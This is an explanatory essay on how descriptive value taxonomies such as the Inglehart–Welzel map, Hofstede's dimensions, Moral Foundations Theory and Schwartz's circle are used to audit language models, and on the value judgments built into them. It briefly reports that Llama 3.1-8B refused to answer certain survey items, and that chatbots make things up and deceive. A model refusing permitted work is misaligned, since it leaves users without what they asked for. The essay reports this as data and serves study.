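# Value judgments built into the descriptive value taxonomies used to audit AI systems

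## Value taxonomies and their use in auditing AI models

A value taxonomy sorts human values into a fixed set of categories or dimensions and provides a way to score them. Psychologists, political scientists and management scholars built the best-known ones between about 1980 and 2005 to compare people and countries. In the 2020s, AI researchers began giving the questionnaires from these taxonomies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see which values the models' answers express and whose values those answers resemble.

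Anyone who builds a value taxonomy has to decide what counts as a value, how many values there are and which ones belong together. Some of these decisions rest on normative commitments, which are stated or unstated judgments about what is good, right or important. The social scientists who made the taxonomies discuss many of these commitments at length, but an AI researcher who downloads a 24-item questionnaire and a table of country scores may never read that discussion.

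### Four frameworks

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place countries on a two-dimensional chart, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which they set out most fully in a 2005 book. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, which combine trust, tolerance, political activity and personal autonomy. The data come from the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people around the world in waves since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) lists the ten indicators that determine a country's position: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and two composite indices, for post-materialism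 (putting freedom and participation ahead of economic and physical security) and for autonomy.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, published his scheme in 1980 after studying surveys of IBM employees in many countries. The current version compares nations on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Researchers score each dimension with four questions from the Values Survey Module.

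Moral Foundations Theory is narrower, covering the concerns that people treat as moral. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed it into a list of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers measure these foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and asks respondents to rate how well each of 36 statements describes them.

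Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, presented his theory of basic values in 1992, along with tests of it in 20 countries. He distinguished ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and arranged them in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) summarises the circle as two oppositions, openness to change against conservation and self-transcendence against self-enhancement. People taking the Schwartz Value Survey rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of different people and rate how much each person is like them.

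### How an audit runs

In the basic procedure, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, researchers adapt an existing instrument, give it to both people and models, and compare the distributions of answers. Each step takes more work than this description suggests, as Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) show in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, where they put the ten cultural-map questions to twelve models.

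Nguyen and Ahmad began by turning survey questions into prompts. Some questions ask about things a model doesn't do, such as trusting neighbours or signing petitions, so they instructed each model to answer as a human being, in some variants an average or typical one. They also told it to return only a number or a category, without reasons. They repeated this in thirty wordings because a model's reply can change with the phrasing.

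Then came the scoring. For the cultural map, auditors use principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses many correlated answers into a few underlying dimensions. Nguyen and Ahmad extracted two components from the country averages, ran the models' answers through the same calculation, and rescaled the results to fit the published map (the horizontal coordinate is 1.81 times the first component plus 0.38). Hofstede's scoring needs only arithmetic. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) gives the formula for a dimension as

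D = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C,

where the Qs are the answers to that dimension's four questions, the λs are weights that come with the survey, and C is a constant that shifts the result into a convenient range.

Studies also differ in how they compare models with human scores. Nguyen and Ahmad plotted their models among 88 countries. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used Hofstede's module and summed the absolute differences between model and country across the dimensions, so a smaller total means a closer match to the United States or to China. Hofstede's manual requires at least 20 respondents per population. The paper met this requirement by collecting 20 sets of answers from each model under each combination of language and cultural prompt, which is quite different from surveying 20 people.

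The last step in the audit is to judge the results. All ten of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expression half of the map. They describe this as a replication of the Western bias that Tao and colleagues had reported for OpenAI's GPT models. The other two models could not be placed. One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, refused under every prompt to rate the justifiability of homosexuality or abortion, and a model's position can't be calculated without those ratings.

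### Three uses of one score

Suppose a questionnaire scores respect for authority from 0 to 10. A chatbot scores 3, and adults in the country where a company plans to launch it average 6. An analyst who writes that the chatbot scored three points below the national sample is describing its answers. The company's auditor writes instead that the chatbot undervalues authority. The auditor is judging the chatbot against an audit baseline, meaning the human scores against which auditors compare a model's, and "undervalues" makes sense only if the chatbot ought to score about 6. If an engineer then retrains the chatbot until it scores 6, the national average has become an alignment target, meaning the scores or behaviour that developers train, steer or prompt a model to reach.

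The auditor must assume something the analyst need not, that this population is the right standard for this product. The engineer must assume that it would be better for the chatbot to score 6 than 3. Someone can accept the auditor's assumption and reject the engineer's. If the chatbot's job is to help citizens file complaints against officials, for example, a low score for deference might be worth keeping. A company could also choose a target of 2, which no population holds, and defend it on grounds unrelated to surveys.

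People move quickly from using value taxonomies to describe AI models to using them to judge and recommend models. In Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, the AI ethics researcher Jordan Loewen-Colón discusses giving nine chatbots a questionnaire that covers 19 human values. The aim was descriptive, to provide some transparency about the systems' biases, and Loewen-Colón warns that chatbots make things up, deceive, and answer the same prompt inconsistently. But he also calls it good news that most of them scored high on universal care and low on the desire for power, and he suggests Claude, Mistral or DeepSeek for fields such as medicine where following rules matters. These judgments and recommendations may be sensible, but they depend on views about medicine and power that are not part of the chatbots' scores.

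The baseline use often enters through vocabulary. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* calls Hofstede's country scores "ground truth", which in machine learning means the answers that count as correct. The phrase is harmless as a description of what Hofstede's surveys found, but once a model loses marks for its distance from those scores, they become a standard of correctness for the model too. The target use can be explicit. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, by Lee, Yi and colleagues at Microsoft Research, calls aligning models' cultural value orientations "critical for safety and user engagement".

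### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim is about how things are, including what people believe, while a normative claim is about how things ought to be, or what is good or right. A survey could refute the descriptive claim "Most adults in this country think children should obey their parents," but it could not settle the normative claim "Children should obey their parents," because a majority can be wrong.

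*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) separates moral benchmarks that start from prescriptive theories, such as utilitarianism (the right act is the one with the best consequences overall), from those that start from descriptive frameworks, such as Moral Foundations Theory. Kierans and colleagues define the difference formally. In their value problem, a model must predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a moral question q. In their norm problem, which requires a moral theory T instead of a population, the model must reach a judgment and justify it by a valid derivation from the principles of T, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other. For example, it might predict public opinion on euthanasia to the percentage point without being able to argue for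 any position, or argue flawlessly from a theory that most of the public rejects.

Audits with value taxonomies address the value problem. A perfect result would establish that a model reproduces the judgments of π, and it would still be an open question whether anyone should want those judgments reproduced, or why π and not some other population. (The norm problem has the same gap, since somebody has to choose T.)

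One response is to keep evaluation strictly descriptive. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluators should reveal what a model is and how it enacts values, and stop declaring what it ought to be. But she does not think this makes evaluators neutral. In her view, instruments help constitute what researchers observe, so the choice of questions and prompts already shapes the model that appears in the results.

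### What a score has to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its users say it measures. An arithmetic test written in difficult English, for example, partly measures reading. A teacher who takes a recent immigrant's low mark on it as proof of weak arithmetic makes an error of construct validity, even if the test was marked correctly.

Kierans and colleagues find the same error in AI research that treats scores on moral foundations as evidence of moral reasoning. A high score for care means that a respondent treats harm as morally important. Utilitarians, who add up harms across everyone affected, can score high. So can followers of Immanuel Kant, who refuse to use a person merely as a means, however much harm this would prevent. Because the two groups may reach opposite verdicts on the same case, an auditor cannot tell from the care score which verdict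 a model would reach or whether it could defend one.

A valid measure must at least be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results when repeated. To test this, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation across random seeds (repeated runs of an identical prompt) to the variation across wordings for each model and question, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, meaning that noise exceeded the differences an auditor would want to interpret. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, but barely moved Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the twelve models were small and well behind the strongest of late 2026, but GPT-4o also had ratios above 1 on six of ten questions. The models' shared lean towards self-expression persisted despite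 this noise, but the measurements could not reliably give precise coordinates for a single model.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, so that their scores can be compared. A question about whether people have ever signed a petition can lack this property. Those who haven't may simply not care about politics if they live in a country where signing is safe, but may be committed dissidents in a country where it can get someone fired. Ranking the two countries by their average answers would mean counting fear as lack of interest in politics.

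This requirement is harder to meet when comparing people with models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, call the issue construct equivalence, meaning whether "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. A model that answers as "an average human being" may be giving its estimate of other people's values, and the auditor cannot tell from the score alone. There is also some statistical evidence of a mismatch. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recounts earlier studies that applied factor analysis, a search for answers that rise and fall together, to models' responses on personality tests. The groupings were arbitrary and did not match those in human data, and a value test did similarly badly. If a model's answers do not cluster the way human answers do, a score for "security" or "openness" combines items that may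 be only weakly related in that model.

### How common these audits are

Ye and colleagues reviewed studies in which researchers gave language models psychological tests, and all four frameworks appear in their review. Schwartz's theory is the most widely used for values, though researchers also regularly use the World Values Survey and Hofstede's module. For morality, the review reports a large body of work with Moral Foundations Theory. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) found 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence, including 2 from 2020 and 34 from 2024, with the field doubling about every 14 months. Moral Foundations Theory was the most common framework, with only 9 papers. In 52 of the 69, researchers compared models' judgments with some reference standard. The count excludes some studies that dealt only with alignment or cultural identity, so it is a poor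 guide to how often audits use the cultural map or Hofstede's dimensions. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, analysed 105 cultural evaluations, not all of them built on these taxonomies. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) mentions a standing Microsoft Research Asia leaderboard that scores 33 models on 27 Schwartz value dimensions.

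Audits often find that models resemble WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations. Joseph Henrich and colleagues introduced the acronym in 2010 to criticise psychologists for generalising about humanity from the unusual populations they mostly studied. The criticism also applies to the instruments used in the audits. Snoswell and colleagues observe that almost all the theoretical frameworks in their sample come from Western philosophy and psychology, so an auditor may well be using categories that Western scholars chose to judge whether a model is too Western.

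Evaluative language appears even in summaries of results. Ye and colleagues describe models in Schwartz's terms, reporting that they lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and away from power and achievement. They also report that larger models generally align more closely with "desirable human values". Questionnaire scores can establish this second claim only if someone has already decided which values are desirable.

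Ready-made taxonomies appeal to researchers because much of the work on AI alignment leaves values undefined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% neither define nor describe values, 90% treat them as measurable, and 91% do not identify whose values they mean. The readers agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defines value, so the first figure is rough, but the gap is wide. Adopting Schwartz's circle or the cultural map makes a study clearer by supplying a definition, a published instrument and named populations for comparison. The researcher also takes on its creators' decisions about which values count and which ones oppose each other, and with the cultural map, a theory of how societies change as they grow richer and more secure. Which of these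 decisions the researcher implicitly endorses depends on which are built into the scores, and on whether the researcher means to describe a model, judge it or change it.

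## How a description can carry a value judgment

People can usually accept a single survey finding without making a value judgment. Charles Taylor's *Neutrality in Political Science* (1967) gives the example that French workers tended to vote Communist, which people could agree was true whether they deplored it or welcomed it. Scores from a value taxonomy are often neutral in the same way. If grandparents rate obedience two points higher than their grandchildren do, both admirers and critics of obedience can accept that the gap exists.

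The dispute is about whether the choices behind such a score involve value judgments. Somebody decided to ask about obedience, grouped it with other items, labelled the scale and proposed a theory to explain the gap. Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argues that theories of society favour some values over others. Other writers find value judgments in the definitions of variables and the names of scales. Their opponents, many of whom follow the German sociologist Max Weber, reply that researchers can study morally important matters without taking sides.

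### Taylor's value slope

Taylor disagreed with the many political scientists of his day who believed that their theories were as neutral as their individual findings. His argument begins with the point that societies can be classified in endlessly many ways, most of which explain nothing. One of his examples is McCarthyism, the campaign against suspected Communists in American public life around 1950. A political scientist might trace it to rivalry between president and Congress, to the personalities of certain Americans, to a newly rich group shut out of the eastern establishment, or to the country's new position in the world. Researchers have to decide which of these factors matter before they can know what facts to collect.

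Anyone who adopts what Taylor calls a theoretical framework accepts that societies vary along certain dimensions and denies that they really vary along others. A Marxist, for instance, holds that capitalist societies do not differ in who has power, whichever party is in office.

Taylor's next premise is that the dimensions of a political theory concern things people need, want or pursue, such as peace, security and a say in how they live. He holds that meeting a human need is always a reason to call something good, though other reasons can outweigh it. So once a theorist has mapped how societies can differ in ways that bear on human needs, some positions on the map will look better than others. Taylor calls this ranking the map's "built-in value slope".

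Taylor's main case is *Political Man*, in which the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the conditions for stable democracy. Lipset thought the struggle between rich and poor never ends and only changes its form, so if a society seems free of conflict, some group has lost the means to press its claims. Taylor pictures the remaining possibilities as an L. At one end are societies with divisions so deep that only violence and despotism can contain them. At the other end are peaceful societies that a minority runs for its own benefit. Democracies sit at the corner, where organised groups fight out their differences peacefully.

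A reader who accepts this map will find it hard to prefer either end. Lipset wrote that democracy is "the good society itself in operation", and he called this a premise of his book. Taylor thinks "upshot" would be less misleading, because the preference results from the analysis. The map also rules out rival ideals. Followers of Rousseau hoped for citizens united behind a general will, and Marxists hoped for a society without classes. If Lipset is right about conflict, neither is possible, and attempts to achieve them will end with some group silenced.

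R. M. Hare and others held that facts support a value judgment only when someone adds a premise such as "peace is better than violence", and that people ultimately choose such premises without further grounds. On this view, the map alone implies no value judgment. Taylor responds with the example of a man who opposes wider access to medical care because too many people would then be dressed in white. His listeners could not tell whether he was judging the policy to be bad or merely expressing a dislike of doctors. Taylor argues that a claim counts as a judgment of good or bad only if the reasons for it are connected with what people need, want or seek.

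Moral philosophers still dispute whether a description alone can entail a value judgment, but the argument that taxonomies aren't neutral doesn't depend on the answer. Even if Hare is right that an extra premise is logically necessary, nearly every reader already believes that peace is better than violence and will supply that premise without noticing.

### Overriding and undermining a valuation

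Taylor also offers a test of how firmly a valuation belongs to a framework. Someone *overrides* a valuation by agreeing that the thing is good in the way claimed but insisting that something else matters more. Someone *undermines* it by denying that the thing has the property that supposedly made it good. Taylor claims that people can override a valuation while keeping the framework, but must change the framework to undermine it.

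Harry Lime, the racketeer in the film *The Third Man*, thought that bloodshed was good for art. A person with this opinion can accept everything in Lipset's account, including that peace is politically better, and still give up peace for great paintings. But someone who believes, as Hegel did about war, that a state needs occasional violence to stay healthy disputes the account itself. If peaceful democracies stagnate and then collapse or fall to an invader, they no longer occupy a stable position on the map. The L then has the wrong shape, and Lipset has neglected a dimension that runs from tension to stagnation.

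A critic with a different view of human needs might say that people are happier under norms they never question, so an oligarchy over an uneducated majority is better than a democracy. Taylor replies that changing the list of needs also changes the predictions, because unhappy citizens act on their unhappiness. If democracy leaves people rootless, they will look for certainty elsewhere, and democracies will be less stable than Lipset supposed.

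This is the weakest step in the argument, because it works only for needs that affect how people behave. A critic could agree with Lipset about everything people do, including that they demand a say in government once they are educated, and still think that having a say does them no good. The critic would predict the same elections as Lipset but rank the societies differently. Taylor could treat the objection as an override that appeals to something outside politics, but that fits poorly because the critic does not concede that having a say is good.

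Taylor's official conclusion is more modest and easier to defend. He writes that a framework only "tends to support" its values, so that only people who reject those values need to give further reasons. Among the taxonomies that auditors use, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map is the most similar to Lipset's theory, since Inglehart and Welzel also explain why societies move from one part of the map to another.

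A description can carry a value judgment even when its writers say it doesn't. In *Power and Society*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan said their formulations were descriptive throughout. Yet they called a government libertarian if "initiative, individuality and choice are widespread" under it, and authoritarian if obedience, conformity and coercion are typical. They also contrasted "juridical" government, which follows specified rules, with "tyrannical" government, which decides arbitrarily. Taylor thinks milder wording would not have helped, because the judgment comes from the pair of alternatives. Someone who wanted to defend rule outside the law, as Plato did, would never agree that "arbitrary" describes it. The same can happen with any two-ended scale of values if admirers of one end wrote the descriptions of both.

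### Mixed claims

Taylor needs a theory that explains something. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, finds value judgments in the definition of a single variable. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), calls a claim mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment about what that variable is. ("Prudential" here means concerning what is good for a person.)

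Researchers can use data to test whether long commutes are associated with lower well-being, but first they have to decide what well-being is. Psychologists have three main answers: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

How researchers define well-being limits what they can find. Those who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire cannot find that a constant complainer is doing well, and those who measure emotions cannot find that a tortured artist is. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. If they are right, whether economic growth is good for people also depends on which definition a government has picked.

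Researchers can make a mixed claim without making the value judgment themselves. Alexandrova points out that they may just follow a procedure that the founders of their research programme adopted. An AI researcher who downloads a finished questionnaire is usually in this position.

But a claim *about* people's values can be purely descriptive. Someone can report that grandparents prize obedience without having any opinion of obedience. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, Weber called it an "almost inconceivable misunderstanding" to think he was forbidding science to study people's evaluations. A claim about values becomes mixed when its variable is something like moral maturity or cultural development, because nobody can say who has more of these without a view about what is worth having. Some terms can be used either way. "Moral concern" is descriptive if it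 covers whatever respondents treat as moral, but value-laden if the researcher uses it only for concerns that really are moral.

Alexandrova identifies two dangers in mixed claims. *Inattention* is the failure to notice the value judgment. She quotes a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Economists who talk this way define how much good something does people as what they will pay for it, and see no value judgment to justify. *Imposition* happens when researchers bring in a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. Some eminent economists have proposed measuring national well-being by the balance of positive and negative emotions alone. Citizens who think that a nation's well-being includes trust, kindness or justice could fairly object.

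She would still keep mixed claims in science, under three rules. Researchers should state the value judgments in their measures and check whether the finding holds under rival definitions. If the finding does not hold, they should put the choice of definition to a deliberation that includes the people it will affect.

Conventional testing of questionnaires can make value judgments easier to overlook. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, a post about her 2017 book, Alexandrova observes that psychometricians (specialists in psychological measurement) mostly check a well-being questionnaire against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. They exclude arguments about what well-being is because they consider them unscientific. Choosing what to measure then looks like a technical question that a high correlation could settle, even though two questionnaires will also correlate highly if they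 share the same narrow idea of well-being.

### Values as part of a test's validity

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, thought that anyone who validates a test should also examine its values. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treats validity as a property of a score's meaning and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. A score's meaning has value implications at three levels: the label on the construct (the quality the test is supposed to measure), the theory around the construct, and the broader ideology behind the theory, such as a view of what a fully functioning person is like.

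A value judgment is easiest to see in a label. A questionnaire might measure how readily people change their plans. A psychologist could label the two ends of its scale "flexible" and "rigid", or "fickle" and "steadfast", without changing any item or score. A manager choosing whom to promote would interpret the same score very differently depending on the labels. Messick considers such value implications integral to a score's meaning because they often trigger decisions.

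Messick sorts validation into four overlapping tasks. The test user needs evidence that the score means what people take it to mean, and evidence that it is relevant and useful for the purpose at hand. The user must also appraise the values that come with the interpretation, and the social consequences of using the test. Messick had made some of these distinctions earlier, in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he treated the quality of a measure as a matter of scientific evidence and the appropriateness of its use as a matter of ethics. He added that even an interpretation has value implications.

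According to Messick, bad consequences count against a test's validity only if they come from a flaw in the measurement. Either the test leaves out an important part of what it should cover, or it also measures something irrelevant, as an arithmetic test written in difficult English does. If an accurate test reveals a troubling difference between groups, that is a matter for social policy. Similarly, a scale with a flattering label at one end may still measure accurately.

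Measurement specialists disagree about this broad idea of validity, and some object that including values and consequences overburdens it. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, describes this as a dispute between conservatives and liberals, and argues that a validity framework can include a test's intended and unintended effects. An auditor doesn't have to take a side, because someone who uses "validity" to mean only accuracy still needs to examine the label and the theory under another name.

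### The defence of neutrality

Weber's defence rests on a distinction between value judgment and value relevance. A value judgment, in his sense, is a practical evaluation of a fact as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A subject has value relevance when a researcher's values make it worth studying. She may choose a question because of her values, but she has to answer it from the evidence. For example, a sociologist may study divorce because families matter to her, and still count divorces the same way as a colleague who thinks marriage is obsolete.

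Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, argues that critics often misread Weber as saying that research can be free of all values. Weber thought that scientists must be committed to truth, and that their other commitments always threaten to bias them. For Weber, neutrality means trying to limit this bias and refusing to present value conclusions as though research had established them.

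Hammersley agrees that how researchers define poverty or social mobility depends partly on values, but he argues that a neutral researcher can work out how the findings change from one definition to another without promoting any of them. He even allows researchers to draw value conclusions if they make them conditional, in the form "if we adopt these values, then given these facts, this policy looks best".

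This defence is a strong reply to Taylor. Lipset's dimensions matter to democrats and to authoritarians, so someone can use them without favouring either. Weber also denied that anyone can derive a norm from a trend. He compared the few Native Americans who had lived around Salt Lake with the many Mormons who settled there later, and argued that both groups were equally well "adapted" in every empirical sense of the word. One observer may take the settlers' numbers and achievements as proof of their superiority, while another may dislike how the settlers achieved them and prefer the earlier way of life in the desert. Weber thought that no one could use science to argue either observer out of their view.

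Yet Weber also saw the problem that worried Taylor. He warned that terms such as "adaptation" conceal value judgments. He thought "progress" was harmless if it meant only that some process had continued, but people usually mean more than that. He also conceded that a lecturer can suggest a value with special force by "letting the facts speak for themselves", and called this the most abhorrent of all abuses. Unlike Taylor, he thought scrupulous researchers could keep such judgments out of their descriptions. But, as Hammersley admits, Weber never dealt effectively with how researchers should choose their value-relevance frameworks, and Taylor thought this choice was the source of the value slope.

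The American philosopher Ernest Nagel put the defence more exactly in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He distinguished appraising, which means approving or disapproving of something, from estimating how far something has the features that a given standard describes. A vet who counts red blood cells and reports that a dog is anaemic is estimating. If she adds that the dog is in a bad way, she is appraising. Alexandrova turns this distinction into a recipe for taking the values out of mixed claims. Let T be a value-laden term, O a way of measuring it and C a finding. The researcher then asserts only:

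If T is measured as O, then C.

The claim "Happiness can impede well-being" relies on an unstated definition of well-being. Stating that definition as a condition gives "If well-being is good functioning over the course of a life, happiness can impede it," which people can accept even if they reject the definition.

Alexandrova thinks that this only moves the value judgment, since somebody still has to choose O. The public disagrees about the definition, and there are too many definitions for scientists to use them all. If scientists leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, they will have to consult them constantly, because questions of value recur throughout a study. Scientists would also waste what they have learned about value from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions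 harm orphans.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers each point. He argues that scientists could use the definition that most people hold, or report how many people hold each one. They could also choose a definition because nobody has studied it yet, which requires no moral opinion. And philosophers or officials who ignored what scientists know about orphans would be doing their own job badly. Peters also denies that mixed claims are a special case. Defining well-being as life satisfaction amounts to deciding to study life satisfaction, and philosophers had long accepted that values help set the research agenda. He suggests that defining terms could count as a preliminary to science, though he allows that this depends on what one thinks science is.

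He argues that the conditional form avoids both of Alexandrova's dangers. It prevents inattention because the definition stays explicit, and it prevents imposition because nobody claims that the definition is the best one. But he agrees with her that scientists often fail to make their definitions explicit. He also grants that a small elite working only from an obscure theory of well-being might produce perfectly objective knowledge and still deserve moral criticism for it.

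### What survives

Peters has the stronger argument about what a careful scientist may assert. A conditional statement can be true whatever anyone thinks of the definition in its "if" clause, and auditors can report their findings this way. But this only works while the "if" clause stays attached, and people tend to drop it when they shorten a finding into a headline or a leaderboard column.

Neutrality also has a logical limit, because nobody can act on a conditional alone. Suppose an engineer ships a chatbot because of the finding "If well-being is life satisfaction, this chatbot improves well-being". She must believe that life satisfaction is well-being, or at least that it is worth improving, and either belief is a value judgment that goes beyond the conditional. An analyst who only describes a model's answers can therefore stay neutral, but someone who sets an audit baseline or an alignment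 target cannot.

A modest version of Taylor's argument holds. Weber and Hammersley are right that people with opposed values can share a set of dimensions, and that a description that favors one end of a dimension doesn't prove that end is better. Still, a theorist who presents a choice between initiative and coercion has made it easier to argue for one side. The effect will vary between taxonomies. A bare list of things people say they care about, with no account of why, hardly favors any of them. A theory that presents some values as what people turn to once their needs are met favors those values much more strongly.

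### Five places where a judgment can enter

Building a value taxonomy involves more decisions than defining well-being does, and a value judgment can enter at five of them. A decision is normative if the reason for it, or the way someone later uses it, depends on a view about what is good or important. Researchers may also make decisions for other reasons, such as dropping an item because respondents misread it or combining two items because people nearly always answer them alike.

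An auditor can't detect a difference on a value that the questionnaire leaves out. If it has no items on piety, a devout respondent and an atheist may get identical profiles, and the auditor would report a perfect match. Even a long list of values can have such gaps, because its authors had to decide which human concerns to count as values.

The way a taxonomy groups and counts values can carry a value judgment. Suppose a questionnaire covers kindness, honesty, and obedience to parents, to officials and to clergy. Ann scores 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3, and Ben scores 6 on everything, so Ben's average is 6 and Ann's is 5.4. If the researcher treats the three kinds of obedience as one value, with a score of 3 for Ann, her average rises to 7 and passes Ben's, even though neither of them has changed an answer. Statistics can show that the three items are correlated, but not whether obedience should count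 once or three times in a total. A researcher who never computes a total avoids this problem, but readers may still count categories and conclude that someone who cares about four of them has a richer morality than someone who cares about two.

A description can carry a value judgment by naming or ranking one end of a scale as higher. A researcher can reverse a scale from 0 to 10 by replacing every score x with 10 − x. The distances between respondents stay the same, since |(10 − x) − (10 − y)| = |x − y|, so an auditor who measures only distance gets the same result. But "scores higher on tolerance" has become "scores lower on strictness", and people rarely hear the two as equivalent. The ranking is more explicit if researchers describe movement towards one end as development or progress.

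Suppose that 80% of a country's people live in the north and average 8 for respect for authority, while the 20% in the south average 3. The national average is 7. An auditor who compares a chatbot with the national average will approve a score of 7, even though it is 4 points above the southern average. A chatbot that matched the southern average exactly would fail, because it would be 4 points below the national one. The arithmetic is correct, but the auditor still needs to defend the decision to represent people by their nation rather than by their region, generation or religious community.

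Older people might value tradition more than younger people do. One possible explanation is that experience has taught them what tradition is good for, which implies that the young have something to learn. Another is that they grew up with little schooling and few choices, and would have valued tradition less in better circumstances, which implies that the old have missed something. In this plain example of Taylor's slope, both explanations fit the same scores, but the ranking of the two groups' views depends on which one we accept.

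An auditor who borrows the scores takes on some of these judgments more directly than others. Selection, grouping and the choice of unit affect the numbers, so the auditor inherits those judgments even without knowing about them. An auditor can discard a label or a theory and keep the data, but this rarely removes the theory's influence completely, because the theory usually guided the choice of items.

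### What "hidden" means

A normative commitment is hidden in an audit if a careful reader could not tell that the result depends on it. "Hidden" does not imply that anyone meant to deceive, and it can apply in two situations.

Sometimes a taxonomy's creator states a value commitment and a borrower leaves it out. Lipset told his readers that he considered democracy the good society. If another researcher used his classification of regimes to score countries and published only the table, readers would not see that commitment, through no fault of Lipset's. The borrower can easily fix this by reading the original work and reporting the commitment stated there.

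In the other, nobody stated the commitment. Alexandrova cites indices of child well-being that combine infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. The researchers do not claim that these things *are* child well-being, but they usually do not say what it is either. Lasswell and Kaplan also belong here, since they wrote out their definitions in full and denied that the definitions contained any evaluation. Readers have to infer a commitment of this kind from the items, the labels and the theory, because a closer reading of the original will not recover it, and the authors may dispute the result.

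A hidden value judgment can still be sound. For example, vaccination probably does belong in an index of child well-being. But while the judgment is hidden, people who would reject it have no chance to object, and people who share it may mistake it for an empirical finding.

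## The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and its theory of human development

The cultural map combines a calculation that turns ten survey answers into a pair of coordinates with a theory of why countries have the coordinates they do and which way they tend to move. The theory contains a normative commitment, which Inglehart and Welzel state in print and defend at some length, but an auditor can place a model on the map using the calculation alone.

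### From ten answers to two coordinates

Inglehart's 1997 map used 22 survey questions. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, cut the list to ten, because a country drops out of the analysis if its survey lacks any one of the questions. They kept questions that had appeared in the same format in all four waves of the World Values Survey to date, and they admit that these are not necessarily the most sensitive indicators. The cut changed the axes little, since each five-question axis correlates at .95 or above with a version built from eleven questions. Using five questions about religion for the vertical axis would have made its questions correlate more strongly with each other, but they wanted the axis to cover a broader range of topics.

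The table lists the ten answers that count towards the traditional or survival end, with their loadings. A loading is the correlation between a question and its axis, so a loading of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion.

| Axis end | Answer | Loading across countries | Loading across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | God is very important in my life | .91 | .70 |
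| Traditional | Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | .88 | .61 |
| Traditional | Abortion is never justifiable | .82 | .61 |
| Traditional | I have a strong sense of national pride | .81 | .60 |
| Traditional | I favour more respect for authority | .73 | .51 |
| Survival | Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life | .87 | .59 |
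| Survival | I am not very happy | .81 | .59 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | .77 | .58 |
| Survival | I have not signed a petition and would not | .74 | .54 |
| Survival | You have to be very careful about trusting people | .46 | .44 |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe the calculation step by step, because they had to reproduce the map before placing five GPT models on it. They first standardised each answer by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Principal component analysis then found ten weights, one for each standardised answer z, so that the sum

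PC = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

varied as much as possible from one respondent to the next. A second set of weights captured as much as possible of the remaining variation. Next came varimax rotation, which turns the two axes together until each question counts heavily on one of them and lightly on the other. Finally, Tao and colleagues rescaled the two components to match the published map:

x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38

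y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01

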